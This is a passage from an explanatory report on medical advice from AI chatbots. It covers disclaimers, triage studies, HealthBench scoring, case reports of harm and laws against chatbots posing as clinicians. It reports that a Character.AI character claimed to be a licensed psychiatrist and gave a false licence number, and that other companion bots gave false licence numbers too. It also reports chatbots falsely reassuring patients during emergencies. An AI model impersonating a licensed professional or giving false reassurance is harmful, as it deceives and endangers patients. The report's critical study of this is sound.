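People rated the less accurate AI answers slightly above the doctors' answers on all three measures, though these differences weren't significant. In a separate experiment, participants could tell AI answers from doctors' answers only about half the time, no better than guessing. This supports clearly labeling the source wherever it isn't obvious.

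The evidence that people trusted these answers too much is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An answer counted as "low accuracy" if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes", so the category includes answers that no physician considered wrong. These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians, who rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. People may therefore have been right to trust the two equally.

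The doctors' answers were also a weak comparison. They averaged 47 words, and some were hurried and full of typing errors, which may explain why people found them harder to understand. GPT-3 is also far behind current models. The more lasting finding is that people called 87% of the AI's doubtful answers valid, only 8 points fewer than its good ones, so they had little ability to identify the doubtful ones by themselves.

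### Do people ignore disclaimers or take them as honesty?

A disclaimer could gradually lose its effect as people learn to skip it, which researchers call habituation or banner blindness. It could also fail from the start by raising trust, if people notice it and think better of the chatbot for admitting its limits.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a survey in which 52 people rated short texts on finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. People rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for bold disclaimers, 3.26 for banners and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer. The scale can't measure much, because people reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer.

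The evidence for banner blindness is that, among the texts about AI, those with banners scored 3.11 and those without a disclaimer scored 3.12. Each person saw only about ten texts, and Todkar didn't vary how often they saw a disclaimer, so the survey couldn't show that people were getting used to disclaimers. The idea that disclaimers seem honest comes from written comments, such as one from a person who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. These comments show that some people react this way, but not how many do or whether their reactions outweigh those of others.

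Bickmore's interviews contain similar comments. One participant liked the disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Another thought it was there to protect the company, and a third found the advice more credible without it. The disclaimer didn't necessarily mislead the participants who welcomed it, since several also said it reminded them not to follow the advice automatically.

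The experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives a stronger test of the honesty explanation. One group of its trust questions covered AI assistants' character and competence, including whether people would call them honest. If warnings made AI seem more honest, scores on these questions should have risen, but they fell along with all the others. However, the cards came from the researchers, not the chatbot, and people may give a chatbot more credit for admitting its own faults than for having someone else list them.

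Metzger found that disclaimers didn't change trust. This could be because nobody read the disclaimer, or because it reassured some people and worried others by about the same amount.

Habituation is very plausible, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test it. Zhou's participants saw the cards once, and Bo's answered four questions. Some of Bickmore's participants predicted that they would stop taking the disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time. Bickmore and colleagues also cite a review of research on spoken warnings, which found that people become annoyed by frequent warnings and ignore them, especially after false alarms. Chatbot disclaimers seem likely to have the same problem, because most of the answers they accompany are right. A proper test would have to follow users for weeks and measure whether they checked wrong answers less often over time.

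Bo and colleagues suggest varying a disclaimer's wording or showing it only when errors are especially likely. The second option would keep the disclaimer rare, but the chatbot would have to identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong, and even GPT-6 Sol was highly confident in most of its wrong answers to medical questions.

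## Tests with symptoms and lab results

Getting the right care in time matters more for a person with chest pain than what they think of a chatbot's wording. Some studies test this outcome more directly than the experiments on hedges and disclaimers did. Researchers give a medical case to a chatbot, or to a person using one, and check whether the chatbot's advice or the person's decision matches what doctors would choose.

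### The same chatbot with and without a person

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, tested chatbots with users and on their own. The researchers gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as caring for themselves at home or calling an ambulance. Some participants got help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use any source, and mostly used Google. The researchers also gave the ten scenarios directly to the models.

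| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. If they had passed on every detail and copied the model's answer, they would have gained about 60 percentage points in identifying conditions but only about 12 in choosing the level of care, because the models often got the level of care wrong. The level of care probably matters more to a patient, because someone who reaches hospital without having heard of gallstones can still get the diagnosis there.

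About half of the mistakes in the transcripts seemed to come from users leaving out important information, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, which reprints a New York Times report. One participant described stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, while the full scenario pointed to gallstones.

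In another scenario, the patient had a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. When one participant typed all three symptoms, GPT-4o replied that it might be a migraine or a tension headache, and suggested resting in a dark room, taking painkillers and consulting a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. When a second participant added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the "worst headache ever", GPT-4o said to go to the emergency room because it could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

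The dangerous answer contained a hedge and a referral, but the hedge covered only two fairly harmless explanations, and the referral involved waiting. The answer needed to mention meningitis, or at least ask how quickly the headache had started. Adding "I'm not a doctor" wouldn't have fixed the hedge or the referral. The mistake wasn't purely the user's, since the first message already mentioned a stiff neck and pain from light.

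Better wording could therefore have prevented some of the errors, but it can't supply a symptom the user never typed. Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, told the newspaper that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. OpenAI replied that it had phased out the model used in the trial and that current ChatGPT models are roughly six times more likely to ask them.

Current models would probably do better, but it is hard to predict by how much. In the trial, neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor simulated patients predicted how real people would fare. The participants were also acting out invented illnesses, and they might describe real symptoms of their own more fully or less calmly.

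*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a more encouraging study by Cotte and colleagues, which looked at what patients intended to do, and what care they actually got, after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. The platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. A product designed for this one task may collect a patient's history more systematically than an open-ended chat does.

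### ChatGPT Health and the two kinds of triage error

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health product soon after its January launch. The researchers wrote 30 cases, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab values and vital signs. They varied each version in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or having a friend play down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency in each of the 960 resulting conversations.

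Half of the conversations were about cases with a single correct level:

| Correct level of care | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 35.2% | 64.8%, all overtriage |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48.4% | 51.6%, all undertriage |

The overtriage was mostly mild. When people could have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health usually told them to schedule a doctor's visit and never sent them to an emergency department.

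The undertriage was more serious, but the 51.6% rate comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check with stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery, ChatGPT Health didn't undertriage in any of its 128 responses. It seems to have had trouble with emergencies that were still developing, not with all emergencies.

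In one asthma answer, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then argued for waiting because the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. That is true, but a large enough chance of respiratory failure is reason to go to hospital, even without proof.

In borderline cases, where doctors would accept either of two levels of urgency, reassurance from friends or family also raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Only 21 of those 40 changes were toward less urgent care, so the effect was closer to instability than to consistent false reassurance.

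Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* reports that OpenAI objected that people are meant to give ChatGPT Health more context through follow-up questions, not rely on a single response. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that having to pick one triage level left no room for hedged advice covering several possibilities. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, also notes in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that they tested the product at a single point in time and plan to test updated versions.

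### How the answer format changes the error rate

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases, without the variations in race and social setting, to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared four formats, two with the original wording and two with messages rewritten to sound like a patient. The models answered either with a letter for the level of urgency or in ordinary prose, which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then converted into a letter.

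| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Patient-style | Prose | 50% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 21% |

All the undertriaged prose answers to patient-style messages fell into the 24-to-48-hour category, and many included advice to be seen that day, so this result may not mean that models give more dangerous advice in ordinary conversation. For ketoacidosis without lab results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The scoring models had instructions to grade the main recommendation and ignore its conditions.

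A patient who followed that whole answer would probably get to hospital in time, but one who read only "get seen today" might book an evening appointment. The danger depends on how carefully people read the answer, which this study didn't test.

The asthma case without test results is also disputable. In every format, the models usually chose a level below "emergency". But the physician who reviewed a sample of answers didn't agree that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. The physician also rated 20 of the 23 answers safe, though the sample was weighted toward difficult cases. One physician's opinion is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that the 51.6% measures how often the models give dangerous advice.

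The format doesn't always have the same effect. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-5.2 on their own asthma case. It chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in prose all 25 times. The researchers caution that each format required a new answer, so the models may have changed their advice as well as the way they expressed it.

Across all 60 cases, when the models answered in prose and the message included findings such as lab values, 4.7% of the scorers' judgments were undertriage and 10.6% were overtriage. With symptoms and history alone, the figures were 14.3% and 13.1%. Leaving out the findings roughly tripled undertriage but raised overtriage much less, so the models didn't respond to the missing information mainly by becoming more cautious.

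### Breathing problems and psychiatric emergencies

In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues used three chatbots' ordinary websites to ask them 150 questions about asthma, pneumonia and other respiratory problems (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Two-thirds of the questions came from public patient enquiries, and a third of all 150 described emergencies. Respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

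| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undertriage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Undertriage, emergencies | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Acceptable triage, emergencies | 84% | 72% | 62% |
| Major safety errors, all questions | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

Nobody can overtriage an emergency, so the undertriaged and acceptable answers should add up to 100%. They fall short by 8 to 16 percentage points, probably because the remaining answers didn't clearly tell the patient how soon to get care. Such an answer leaves a patient who can't breathe to judge the urgency alone, though it might look cautious because it makes no firm claim.

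The chatbots also sometimes changed their advice. When the researchers asked every question again in a new conversation, ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent advice 94.0% of the time and Grok 4.1 84.7%. About one patient in seven could therefore have got meaningfully different advice from Grok by asking again.

Patients probably can't spot these errors from a chatbot's stated confidence. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they undertriaged an emergency.

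### What each error costs

Undertriage is the worse error for an individual patient, though Xiao and colleagues note that overtriage can cause anxiety as well as unnecessary visits. Across a health service, overtriage can affect more people, because minor complaints are far more common than emergencies. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, of whom 10 have an emergency and 600 could safely stay at home. With ChatGPT Health's error rates, about 5 of the 10 would be told to wait a day or two, and about 390 of the 600 would be told to see a doctor they didn't need. If all 390 went, at $200 a visit, the appointments would cost $78,000 and take up time that doctors could spend on sicker patients.

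Sending everybody to hospital would prevent the undertriage of those five people but add hundreds of emergency visits. Telling urgent cases from non-urgent ones more accurately could reduce both undertriage and overtriage. Triage tests need to report the two errors separately, because a chatbot can score well on one by doing badly on the other.

Cha, in *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*, reports a West Health and Gallup survey in which 14% of people who used AI for health information said it had led them to skip seeing a provider.

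### How HealthBench scores caution

AI companies can't run a trial with 1,298 people every time they change a model, so they rely on automated tests. The best known for health conversations is OpenAI's HealthBench. Physicians write a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good answer should contain. According to OpenAI, HealthBench assesses qualities including safety, awareness of context, and whether the model advises people to seek medical care when appropriate. OpenAI wants models to recognise when they need more context and to explain uncertainty without overstating confidence.

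Each criterion has a point value, which is negative if the criterion describes something harmful. A grading model determines which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. The invented rubric below scores the arithmetic section's three answers to the well man with a potassium reading of 6.8.

| Criterion | Points | Firm answer | Blanket-hedged answer | Calibrated answer |
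| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells him to go to hospital today | +10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Says the reading may be real or false | +5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks about kidney disease and medicines | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells him he can ignore the result | −8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Score out of 20 | | −40% | 25% | 75% |

The blanket-hedged answer gets some credit for admitting uncertainty but none for its referral, because "you may wish to consult a professional" doesn't tell the man to go today. The calibrated answer could reach 100% by adding a question about his kidneys. Adding "I'm not a doctor" wouldn't change any score, since it isn't part of any criterion.

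A rubric like this can reward a hedge, an urgent referral and a question separately, which a single mark for accuracy can't do. But the test's balance between caution and usefulness depends on the points the physicians assign. If they deducted 2 points instead of 8 for telling the man to ignore the result, the test would penalize false reassurance much less. A long answer can also earn points by mentioning everything, which is one reason to adjust scores for length.

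HealthBench scores have risen considerably since GPT-4o, the model used in the *Nature Medicine* trial. OpenAI reports 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for its later model o3. On HealthBench Hard, a set of more challenging conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.0% and o3 scored 31.6%. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. It could apparently do most of what doctors agreed on, but people who used it in the trial did no better than people who used Google.

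A newer test, *HealthBench Professional*, uses conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT about patient care, documentation and research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores from its launch:

| Source of the answers | Score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
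| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Later models have scored higher. Vellum, a software company, lists length-adjusted scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. But clinicians describe cases in professional terms and usually know which details matter, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model would respond to a frightened person who types a single line.

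The grading model also affects the results. *MeditronFO* (2026) scored one of OpenAI's open-weight models using Google's Gemma as the grader instead of the original, GPT-4.1. The resulting scores were 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published figures on the full HealthBench test and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard, but 6.4 points lower on HealthBench Consensus. These gaps are large enough to change how competing models rank, so comparing their scores means little unless the same grader marked all of them.

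### When lab results help and when they mislead

Researchers have tested chatbots on symptoms more thoroughly than on the lab results that patients paste into a chat. Much of the older evidence concerns medical knowledge. *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* describes a study in which an early version of ChatGPT answered 50.7% of 65 laboratory questions correctly and gave incomplete or partly correct answers to another 23.1%. In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026) gave 100 laboratory cases to newer models, including ChatGPT-5.2, and had experts score safety separately from diagnosis. However, these were teaching cases, which are very different from a patient asking whether to worry about a result flagged as abnormal.

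The most useful evidence on reassurance comes from the ChatGPT Health test, because each case appeared both with and without findings such as lab values. In nonurgent cases, adding these findings cut overtriage from 95.3% to 34.4%. In emergencies, undertriage rose from 46.9% to 56.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Four cases show how differently the added findings could work:

| Case | Error counted | Symptoms only | With findings |
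| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild sore throat | Overtriage | 13 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Undertriage | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Undertriage | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts involving pills | No crisis banner | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

In the sore throat case, a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count were good reasons to be less worried, so ChatGPT Health was right to stop sending the patient to a doctor.

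In the ketoacidosis case, the emergency was that the patient's blood was too acidic. But one of the answers that undertriaged the case described potassium and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, as "currently okay, which is reassuring". When it was given no lab results, ChatGPT Health sent this patient to the emergency department every time. The normal values seem to have led it to give too little weight to the abnormal ones that mattered.

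The patient with suicidal thoughts had normal thyroid, blood count and metabolic tests, none of which shows whether someone is safe. ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours with or without these results, which was one of two levels the physicians had accepted as suitable. But it showed a crisis helpline banner every time the results were left out and never when they were included. The banner appeared in only four of 14 versions of suicidal cases.

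These tests don't measure whether chatbots warn patients about faulty samples, because Ramaswamy and colleagues scored the urgency of the advice and treated the lab values in their cases as accurate. If they had used the man with the potassium of 6.8, "go to hospital" would have been correct whether or not the answer mentioned that his reading was probably false. A better study would include results that are likely to be wrong and score both the referral and the advice to repeat the lab test. Researchers could also ask patients how much the explanation worried them, since an answer can recommend the right level of care and still cause needless alarm.

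### Asking a question first

Cha describes a study in which researchers gave 21 models 29 cases from a medical reference work and revealed the details in stages. With only the first details, such as a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain, the models settled too early on one diagnosis and were wrong 80% of the time. They did well once they had more complete information. The researchers ran the tests during 2025, so current models may be less prone to this error, but no model can diagnose much from only a patient's age and abdominal pain.

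Chatbot answers don't always include questions about missing information. In the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of prose answers contained at least one direct question to the patient. The share was 52% for Gemini 3 Flash and 17% for Claude Opus 4.6. The study ended after the first answer, so it couldn't measure how much a patient's reply would have improved the triage. The researchers propose scripting patients' replies in advance, so that a model's questions could be answered before its advice is scored.

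A chatbot's questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half first answered two questions from the chatbot about their preferences. Those who did were more satisfied with the recommendations, but spent less time reviewing them and more often accepted them unchanged, including recommendations that broke a stated requirement. They were most likely to miss mistakes in the part of the decision that a question had covered.

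The experiment had no medical tasks, but a parent who has answered a chatbot's five questions about a rash may feel that it has examined the child. A good question could improve the answer but also make its remaining errors harder to notice, so the answer still needs a hedge where the diagnosis is uncertain.

Asking questions can also delay urgent advice. In a possible emergency, such as when someone reports crushing chest pain, a chatbot should tell them to call an ambulance first and ask its questions afterwards.

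### Saying what would change the advice

A chatbot can also make its advice depend on the missing information, as in "go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250". Fraile Navarro and colleagues found conditional advice like this in 60% of prose answers, and in 34 of 48 answers about emergencies. This works even if the patient never replies, but the patient has to be able to check the condition, and someone without a glucose meter can't. In the typical ketoacidosis answer, the chatbot also told people who couldn't check to go to hospital.

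Safety-netting does the same for symptoms that haven't appeared yet. Xiao and colleagues judged it complete in 88% of the relevant answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 79% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% from Grok 4.1. These rates compare respectably with those of the human doctors described earlier, though the cases and standards were different. It is still unclear how many users remember the warning signs or act on them.

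Neither method makes up for a bad main recommendation. GPT-4o's reply about the migraine ended with advice to consult a professional if the symptoms got worse, although they already justified an emergency visit.

Companies may be able to improve the main recommendation fairly easily. In a small extra test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently the patient needs care. GPT-5.3 Instant then chose an acceptable level of care in 90.0% of cases, the best result in the study. The researchers ran this test only once per model, so the gain is promising but not yet reliable.

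### Waiting for a clinician to approve the advice

The most cautious option is for the chatbot to collect the history and draft an answer, but give no individual advice until a clinician approves it. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. A clinician can order a test or examine the patient, which would catch some errors that rewording the answer could not. Approving a draft without doing either adds less, especially now that models outscore physicians on written answers.

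Reviewers also miss mistakes. The physicians in the experiment described earlier often gave up a right answer when the model gave a wrong one. A clinician who signs off dozens of mostly correct drafts an hour might do worse, because they would have little time to form their own opinion of each one.

Approval takes time as well, and speed is a major reason most people turn to AI with health questions. Waiting until the next morning is reasonable for someone who wants to change the dose of a long-term medicine, but could be fatal for the man with high potassium. A company using this system would have to let urgent referrals through immediately and hold back only advice that can safely wait, so the chatbot would still have to do the triage without a clinician.

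## Reported harms and the laws on posing as a clinician

The triage tests used written cases and volunteers, but doctors have also described real patients who fell ill or got care late after asking a chatbot for advice. In these reports the wording of an answer had consequences, although a record of the conversation doesn't always exist.

### Bromide instead of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*'s case journal, describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromism, a poisoning caused by too much bromide that can bring on paranoia and hallucinations. For three months, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide he bought online. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top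 of the normal range. He tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. He recovered over a three-week stay.

One clue was his chloride result, which was far above normal even though he had been avoiding chloride for months. The result was false because the hospital's test can register bromide as chloride. A chatbot that treated the result as accurate might have told him to cut down on salt.

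The man had read about the harms of table salt and decided by himself to remove chloride from his diet. He told his doctors he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. They suspect the answer was about some other use, such as cleaning, but they never saw the conversation, so they couldn't establish what he asked or whether the answer contained a hedge, a disclaimer or a warning.

The doctors inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

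"Context matters" is a blanket hedge that applies to almost any question. Asking "Are you planning to eat it?" would have been much more useful. The question sounds like chemistry, so a chatbot that adds "I am not a doctor" disclaimers only to medical answers could easily leave one out.

OpenAI's response has the same weakness. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The man was changing his diet and probably didn't think he was diagnosing or treating anything.

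### Double vision after a heart procedure

In another case, the doctors did have the patient's chat log. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a man in his sixties who had spells of double vision within days of a catheter ablation, a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who performed the procedure told him the double vision was a harmless after-effect, but that he should see a GP or go to the emergency department if it came back.

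When it came back, he asked ChatGPT. He already suspected a stroke but hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. He typed, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" GPT-3.5 replied that this was possible and suggested medication, blood pressure changes or nerve stimulation as causes. It told him to inform his doctor, and added that in most cases the problem soon goes away by itself.

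He stayed at home. About a day later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke. Scans showed no sign of a new stroke, and he went home after two days with no lasting symptoms.

The chatbot's answer included several hedges and a referral. The published excerpt has no "I am not a doctor" disclaimer, but it omits parts of the answer. As in the reply about migraine in the *Nature Medicine* trial, the hedges covered only fairly harmless explanations, and the referral had no deadline. The chatbot advised telling a doctor, but someone who may be having a stroke needs to go to hospital immediately.

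Saenger and colleagues then asked ChatGPT a different question: "I have visual disturbances after catheter ablation. Could this be a stroke?" This time it told the user not to delay seeking care. They had changed two things, by saying that the user had the symptom and by naming stroke, so it's unclear which change mattered. But Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave a safer answer to the man's original question alone, mentioning tiny blood clots and advising the user to see a doctor right away.

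The report's title blames ChatGPT for the delay more firmly than the evidence supports. The patient's own doctor had also called the symptom harmless, and the patient had ignored the doctor's instruction to get help if it returned. Nobody can establish what he would have done without a chatbot. He later called the doctor's explanation "partly incomprehensible" and the chatbot's answer "precise and understandable", so he seems to have followed the chatbot's reassurance over the doctor's instruction because it was clearer.

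### Why case reports can't give a rate

Case reports can't show how often chatbot advice harms people, because they describe only a few of the people harmed and don't count how many asked. If ChatGPT's advice seriously harmed one in a million of the roughly 300 million people who ask it about health each week, it would harm about 300 people a week, but journals might still publish only a handful of cases. They might publish just as many if the rate were a hundred times lower.

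Published case reports also favour unusual harms. A case is published only if the patient mentions the chatbot, the doctor sees a connection, and the journal's editors find the case interesting. Bromide poisoning is more likely to meet these conditions than a three-day delay in treating an infected cut.

Benefits are even harder to see, because a patient who comes in early on a chatbot's advice looks like any other patient who comes in early. A well-known exception is a 2023 story by the American television programme *Today* about a boy who had seen 17 doctors over three years for chronic pain. His mother typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue restricts the movement of the spinal cord. A neurosurgeon agreed. The story is not a medical case report, and it can't show how many other parents have pursued a wrong suggestion.

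Several lawsuits against OpenAI allege worse harms, but a lawsuit gives only one side's account:

- A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that prevented her seizures, and that she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
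- Another man says that its advice on treatment led to a mental health crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

All three accuse OpenAI of giving medical advice or practising medicine without a licence. None of them depends on ChatGPT having called itself a doctor, which states have accused other chatbots of doing.

### Chatbots that said they were licensed

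Character.AI lets users create and talk to chatbot characters. In 2026, an investigator for Pennsylvania's licensing agency searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes the conversation, in which the investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could judge if medication might help, she replied that it was "within my remit as a Doctor". She claimed to be registered as a doctor in Britain and to have practised for seven years. When he asked about Pennsylvania, she claimed to be licensed there too and gave an invalid licence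 number.

Pennsylvania sued the company on 1 May for the unlawful practice of medicine. It wants a court order to stop the conduct and a preliminary injunction that would apply while the case continues. Under its Medical Practice Act, the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. The company did not respond to a request for comment, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

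Other services had the same problem. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (2026), White reports that journalists looked at ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. In some cases the reporter had to write the description that produced a doctor, so an ordinary user might not come across some of these characters. But a user who asks for a pretend doctor hasn't necessarily agreed to a false answer when they ask whether the licence is real.

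Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Two days later, 40 state and district attorneys general filed a notice in the case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the attorneys general had investigated and found possible violations involving chatbots posing as licensed professionals. They want any buyer to remove characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or lawyers. Of the attorneys general, only Kentucky's had sued by then.

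In November, 42 attorneys general opposed the planned sale, mainly because it included users' private chats (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Character.AI announced in early December that a buyer had won the auction, subject to court approval. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits, but US law exempts those that governments bring to enforce their regulations, so Pennsylvania should be able to continue its lawsuit.

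The company might argue that a character's words are protected speech, but a recent ruling on human doctors suggests that this defence could be difficult. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that a federal appeals court let New Jersey require a state licence for doctors who consult patients by video. The court held that medical licensing is a centuries-old tradition and doesn't face the strictest free-speech test. The case wasn't about AI, and a fictional psychiatrist is not obviously the same as a real one on a video call.

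### California's two laws

One California law prohibits implying that a licensed human is giving the advice, and another requires some AI-written messages to be labeled as such.

The first is the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026. It binds anyone who develops or deploys an AI system, and it covers both advertising and what the system does. It has two main parts:

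1. California already bans unlicensed people from using certain professional titles and terms. Licensing boards can now enforce those bans against AI companies.
2. An AI system may not use wording that indicates or implies that a licensed human is providing its care, advice, reports or assessments.

A chatbot that writes "I'm a licensed psychiatrist" would break this law, but one that writes "This is probably roseola" would not, because a diagnosis doesn't by itself imply that a human doctor wrote it. The name "AI nurse" makes clear that no human is replying, but using it might still break one of the older bans on titles.

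Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so a chatbot that introduces itself as a doctor to 1,000 people could commit 1,000 violations. The law sets no fine of its own, but the relevant board can ask a court for an injunction and use any other remedy it already has. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* lists cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline. It also warns that clinical terminology could break the law if it leads people to believe that a psychologist is replying. That seems right for a service called "Dr. Anna", but it would be strange if a chatbot broke the law just by explaining a diagnosis in the correct terms.

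The second law, AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)*, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The notice goes at the start of a letter or email, at the start and end of a phone call, and on screen throughout a chat or video. The law doesn't apply to a company such as OpenAI when someone at home asks ChatGPT about a rash.

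Messages about billing and appointments are exempt, as is anything a licensed provider has read and reviewed. A clinic can therefore drop the notice once a clinician has checked the draft, even though reviewers sometimes miss mistakes. State regulators can act against facilities and clinics through their licences, and medical boards can discipline doctors. The Medical Board of California (2026) adds that the state's Medical Practice Act does not itself require doctors to tell patients that they use AI.

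California also has a much older ban that could matter more than either law. Section 2052 of the state's professional code, as summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), makes it a crime to diagnose or treat any condition without a licence, punishable by a fine, imprisonment or both. The ban does not require the unlicensed person to have claimed to be a doctor. If courts decided that a company "diagnoses" when its chatbot names a likely illness, labelling the chatbot honestly would not be enough to comply with the ban.

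State officials may soon test how broadly these rules apply. Rohit Chopra, who heads California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, said licensing rules still apply when companies use AI, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026).

### Other American states and the European Union

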